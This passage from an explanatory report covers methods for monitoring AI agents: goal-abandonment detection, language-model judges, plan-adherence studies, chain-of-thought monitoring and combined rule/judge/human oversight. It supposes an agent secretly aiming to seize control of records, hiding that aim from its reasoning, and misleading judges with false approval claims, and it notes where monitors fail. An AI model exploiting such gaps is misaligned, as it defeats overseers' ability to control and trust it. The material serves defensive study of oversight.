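Landmarks depend only on the starting state, the goal and the available actions, whereas causal links belong to one plan and rationale-based monitors follow one planner's reasons for its choices. If the goal specified "a cheaper server" instead of B, and the actions included copying to server C, the landmark "B holds a copy" would become "B or C holds a copy". An agent that switched to C because B's disk was failing would depart from the plan but still reach every landmark.

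### Detecting that an agent has abandoned its goal

Pereira and colleagues' program needs the goal, the descriptions of the actions and a complete list of what the agent has done. It applies two tests to each action.

The first test checks whether the action increased the estimated distance to the goal. The estimate h(*s*) is roughly the number of actions still needed from state *s*. One way to calculate it is to plan for a simpler version of the problem, in which actions never make anything false, and count the steps in the resulting plan.

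The second test is whether the action was unexpected. The program calculates the distance from the current state to each landmark. For a single fact *g*, the distance is 0 if *g* is already true, and otherwise

h_max(s, g) = min over actions *a* that produce *g* of [1 + max over *p* in PRE(a) of h_max(s, p)].

At the start of the database move, this puts the backup and the copy one action away, the verified copy two, the traffic three and the deletion four. The program counts an action as expected if it needs a landmark that is already true, or if it can run now and would produce a landmark that is one action away.

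An action counts as wasted only if it was unexpected and also increased the distance. The program reports that the agent has abandoned the goal if

number of wasted actions > θ × number of actions so far,

where θ is the share of wasted actions that the person relying on the agent will tolerate. The program also reports abandonment if the goal has become impossible, for example because an action has destroyed something that the goal needs and no other action can restore.

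Suppose that, after the comparison, the agent reinstalls B's operating system and erases the copy:

| Action | Estimated steps left, before and after | Expected? | Wasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up A | 5 → 4 | Yes | No |
| Copy A to B | 4 → 3 | Yes | No |
| Compare A and B | 3 → 2 | Yes | No |
| Reinstall B | 2 → 4 | No | Yes |

With θ at 10%, the program allows 0.4 wasted actions out of four, so it reports abandonment. With θ at 30%, it allows 1.2 and reports nothing.

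The 12 address corrections also increase the distance, from one step to two, because the agent has to compare the servers again. But correcting a record on B requires a copy on B, and that landmark is already true, so the program counts the correction as expected rather than wasted. The company still needs the deletion rule to make sure the second comparison happens.

A monitor with a low tolerance can report too early that an agent has abandoned its goal. In one of Pereira and colleagues' examples, a truck makes two unnecessary drives and then goes to the right place. With the tolerance θ set to zero, the program reports that the truck has abandoned its delivery.

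### How well the method works

Pereira and colleagues tested the method on eight standard planning problems, most of them about transport. They generated runs that ended at a different goal and runs that only wasted some steps. The table gives the results for three values of θ (0%, 5% and 10%). As before, precision is the share of reports that were right, and recall is the share of abandoned runs that the program caught.

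| Problem | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-Log (drivers and trucks deliver packages) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Depots (trucks and hoists stack packages) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 80 |
| Easy-IPC-Grid (keys open locked cells) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Ferry (a ferry carries one car at a time) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 / 80 |
| Logistics (trucks and planes) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
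| Satellite (satellites collect and send data) | 80 / 100 / 100 | 80 / 60 / 60 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a maze) | 83 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 60 / 60 |
| Zeno-Travel (passengers and aircraft) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 80 / 80 / 80 |

These figures are high, but they are based on few cases. Each problem had 30 runs, ten for each θ, and every recall figure is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each is based on about five abandoned runs. The researchers also used the distance estimate that had worked best on each problem, and somebody monitoring a new kind of task wouldn't know which estimate to choose.

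Much of the program's accuracy in finding wasted steps comes from the distance estimate. With the landmark test alone, its precision ranged from 1.4% in Sokoban to 41.4% in Ferry. Combining the two tests gave perfect results on two problems but poor ones on Satellite, where the distance estimates often didn't rise when the agent went off course.

The method assumes that the monitor has a record of every action and that each action has the effects listed in its description. If the copying tool leaves every address blank, the estimated distance still falls to zero, because addresses aren't in any description. An agent that wants to control the only live copy also gets closer to the stated goal with every step, so the method can't distinguish it from an honest one. The method can detect an agent that has drifted to another task, got stuck in a loop or begun undoing its own work.

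### Language models as judges

A language model can judge things the action descriptions don't cover, such as whether an email to customers makes sense. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides this judging into seven questions about an agent's goal, plan and actions ("GPA") and gives each to a separate judge with its own instructions.

Two of the questions cover plan adherence (whether the agent carried out the steps it had planned) and goal fulfilment (whether the result satisfies the user's goal). A database move that loses the access permissions would score well on adherence but badly on fulfilment, while a successful move to C would do the opposite.

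The main test used recorded runs of a system in which one agent plans and another searches the web. Human experts had marked the errors in each run. On the 59 runs held back for testing, the judges together found 267 of the 281 marked errors (95%) and correctly located 241 of them in the record. A single judge that looked for every kind of error found at most 154. All the judges were Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, so current models may do better.

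The table compares six of the judges with people. "Same score" is how often a judge and a person gave the same score on a three-point scale. "Consistency" is how closely a judge's scores matched across five readings of the same runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Same score | Recall | Precision | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence | 86.4% | 89.2% | 52.3% | 0.83 |
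| Plan quality | 69.5% | 71.4% | 37.0% | 0.63 |
| Choice of tools | 86.8% | 97.1% | 64.7% | 0.91 |
| Correct use of tools | 72.5% | 96.9% | 87.9% | 0.88 |
| Logical consistency | 88.1% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| Efficiency | 35.6% | 93.3% | 76.0% | 0.93 |

The efficiency judge was the most consistent but agreed with people least. Jia and colleagues suspect that it marked runs down for errors unrelated to efficiency. Getting the same answer from a judge several times is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

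Nearly half of the adherence judge's flags matched no error that the experts had marked. Some of these flags pointed to real errors the experts had missed, so the judge's true precision is probably higher than measured. But these recordings averaged almost five errors each. In ordinary use, where most runs are harmless, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

The results also depend on who does the grading. With the same instructions, the tool-use judge's recall was 96.9% when people decided whether it had found an error and 78.6% when another language model did.

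The published comparisons do not cover goal fulfilment, and Jia and colleagues list better measures of it as future work. This evidence supports using judges to find faulty steps, but it is much weaker on whether a judge can tell when a series of faultless steps fails to serve the goal.

### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

A judge that compares actions with a plan is most useful if departures from the plan are unusual. In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found that they are common. They gave three mid-sized language models household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), under three conditions:

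- The agent acts one step at a time without a plan.
- The agent writes a plan, which then stays in its instructions while it acts one step at a time.
- The agent chooses one of four kinds of plan, and a program built for that kind controls the order of the work.

The four kinds are a fixed plan, a plan the agent revises after each step, a plan divided into subgoals, and a search that tries several plans and keeps the best result.

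For the second condition, a rule-based checker tested whether the agent had carried out all the checkable steps of its plan in order, with other actions allowed in between. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, between 12% and 45% of runs passed, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 68% on WebArena. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

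The figures for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, show how this relates to success:

| Benchmark | Kept to the plan | Succeeded, plan in instructions | Succeeded, program in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 48.0% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 47.2% | 58.0% |

On ALFWorld, more runs succeeded than kept to the plan, so at least a fifth of all runs succeeded while departing from it. On WebArena, at least a fifth of runs kept to the plan but failed. So adherence alone would have been a poor guide to success on both benchmarks.

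Enforcing the structure still helped. The last column uses whichever kind of plan worked best on each benchmark. On ALFWorld, that was the search. When the model chose the kind of plan itself, its success rate on ALFWorld was 72.1%. Part of the search's advantage comes from having several attempts, but it also beat an agent that had no plan but got three attempts, with the same judge picking the best one.

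Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans on ALFWorld from 0 to 3, using a scoring guide modelled on Jia and colleagues'. The ratings correlated only weakly with success, no stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek's step-by-step plans were rated higher on average than its search plans (2.84 versus 2.53) but succeeded in fewer runs (64% versus 91%).

Even deciding whether an agent followed its plan is difficult. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The checker agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that they decline as plans get longer.

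### When following the plan gets in the way

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models. The standard plan was to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and test the fix. They scored each run by

compliance = (phases × order × fidelity)^(1/3),

where the three factors are the share of planned phases that occur, the share that first occur in the right order, and a measure that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. A run that only finds and fixes the code, for example, scores 0.5 on the first factor.

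For two models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed it slightly more closely, though this could be chance. That model tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and follow the plan on hard ones, so departing from the plan could be a sign that the work was going well.

All four models fixed some bugs only when they had no plan, and 4 to 16 such cases per model remained after repeated runs. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had made the model write a reproduction test, but the test was wrong and the model kept changing its fix to pass it. The models may also have seen some of the fixes during training. Still, every model had a lower success rate without the standard plan. With a plan that left out a phase, success rates were often even lower than with no plan, although wrongly formatted tool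 calls badly hurt one model's results.

When the agent departs from the database plan, the company should therefore ask whether the purpose of the step has still been met. If the agent skips the comparison, the company needs to know whether anything else has shown that the copy is good.

### The agent's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that this gives monitors an unusual chance to look for an intention to misbehave before the agent does anything wrong.

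A monitor that reads agents' reasoning can distinguish between agents whose tool calls are identical. Before deleting server A, one agent might write that the servers match and A is no longer needed, while another writes that it can change the passwords on B once A is gone. The monitor can then stop the second agent while A still exists.

An agent's reasoning is stronger evidence of a bad aim when it reveals one than of a good aim when it doesn't. Suppose one agent in 100 aims to control the records, and a monitor flags the reasoning in 60% of such an agent's runs and in 0.5% of other agents' runs. A flag raises the probability of a bad aim from 1% to about 55%. Without a flag, the probability falls only to about 0.4%, and an agent that keeps its aim out of its reasoning would not be flagged.

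Korbak and colleagues state that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in this way.

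The monitor can also check claims in the reasoning, such as a report of errors on B's disk, against readings from other software.

### Combining rules, judges and people

Rules suit limits that the company never wants an agent to cross on its own authority. Judges suit questions of meaning, and people suit decisions that the original approval didn't cover. For the database, the work could be divided like this:

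| Event | First check | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete A without a valid comparison | Rule | The monitor refuses the call |
| A call would take spending above $200 | Rule | The monitor refuses it, and a person may raise the limit |
| The agent wants to correct 12 addresses | Judge | The call runs if the judge finds that it serves the purpose |
| The agent writes an email to every customer | Judge | A person reads the email before it goes out |
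| The agent wants to copy the records to C | Judge | A person decides, with the judge's assessment |
| The agent finds a court order to preserve A | Judge | The deletion waits for a person |

The judge should be able to add restrictions but not lift them, so a call runs only if the rules allow it and the judge doesn't object. If a favourable judgement could override a rule, anyone who misled the judge could get A deleted. This is a practical risk, because in Ray's experiments a false claim of an administrator's approval made judges miss many more violations.

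Judges can also reduce the number of alarms that reach people. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes automated safeguards and human review as two responses that a monitor can trigger. Jia and colleagues suggest matching the judge to the response. Their adherence judge locates most errors but raises many false alarms, so it suits cases where a person reviews every flag. Their tool-use judge locates fewer than half of the errors but is usually right when it points to a particular step, so its findings suit automatic processes.

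Suppose the rules flag 70% of harmful runs and 30% of harmless ones, and a judge then reads only the flagged runs. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others, the results for 10,000 runs are:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the rules | 70 | 2,970 |
| Sent to a person | 63 | 297 |

A person now reviews 360 runs instead of 3,040, but 37 harmful runs are missed. The judge wrongly cleared seven of them and never read the other 30. It could catch some of those 30 if it read every run, but it would also raise more false alarms and cost more to run.

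A second check also adds little if it relies on the same incomplete record, as in the run that left every address blank. The judge would do better if it could fetch a few records from B as a customer would. It also needs a fuller statement of the purpose than "move the records to a cheaper server", including what the company would give up first if cost, speed and safety conflicted.

People make mistakes at the last stage too, especially if they have already approved dozens of similar requests. "Allow copy to C?" is easy to approve without thinking. A better request would include C's price and location, the disk reading from B, and the agent's reason for the change. It would also mention that A is still running, so the decision can wait until morning.
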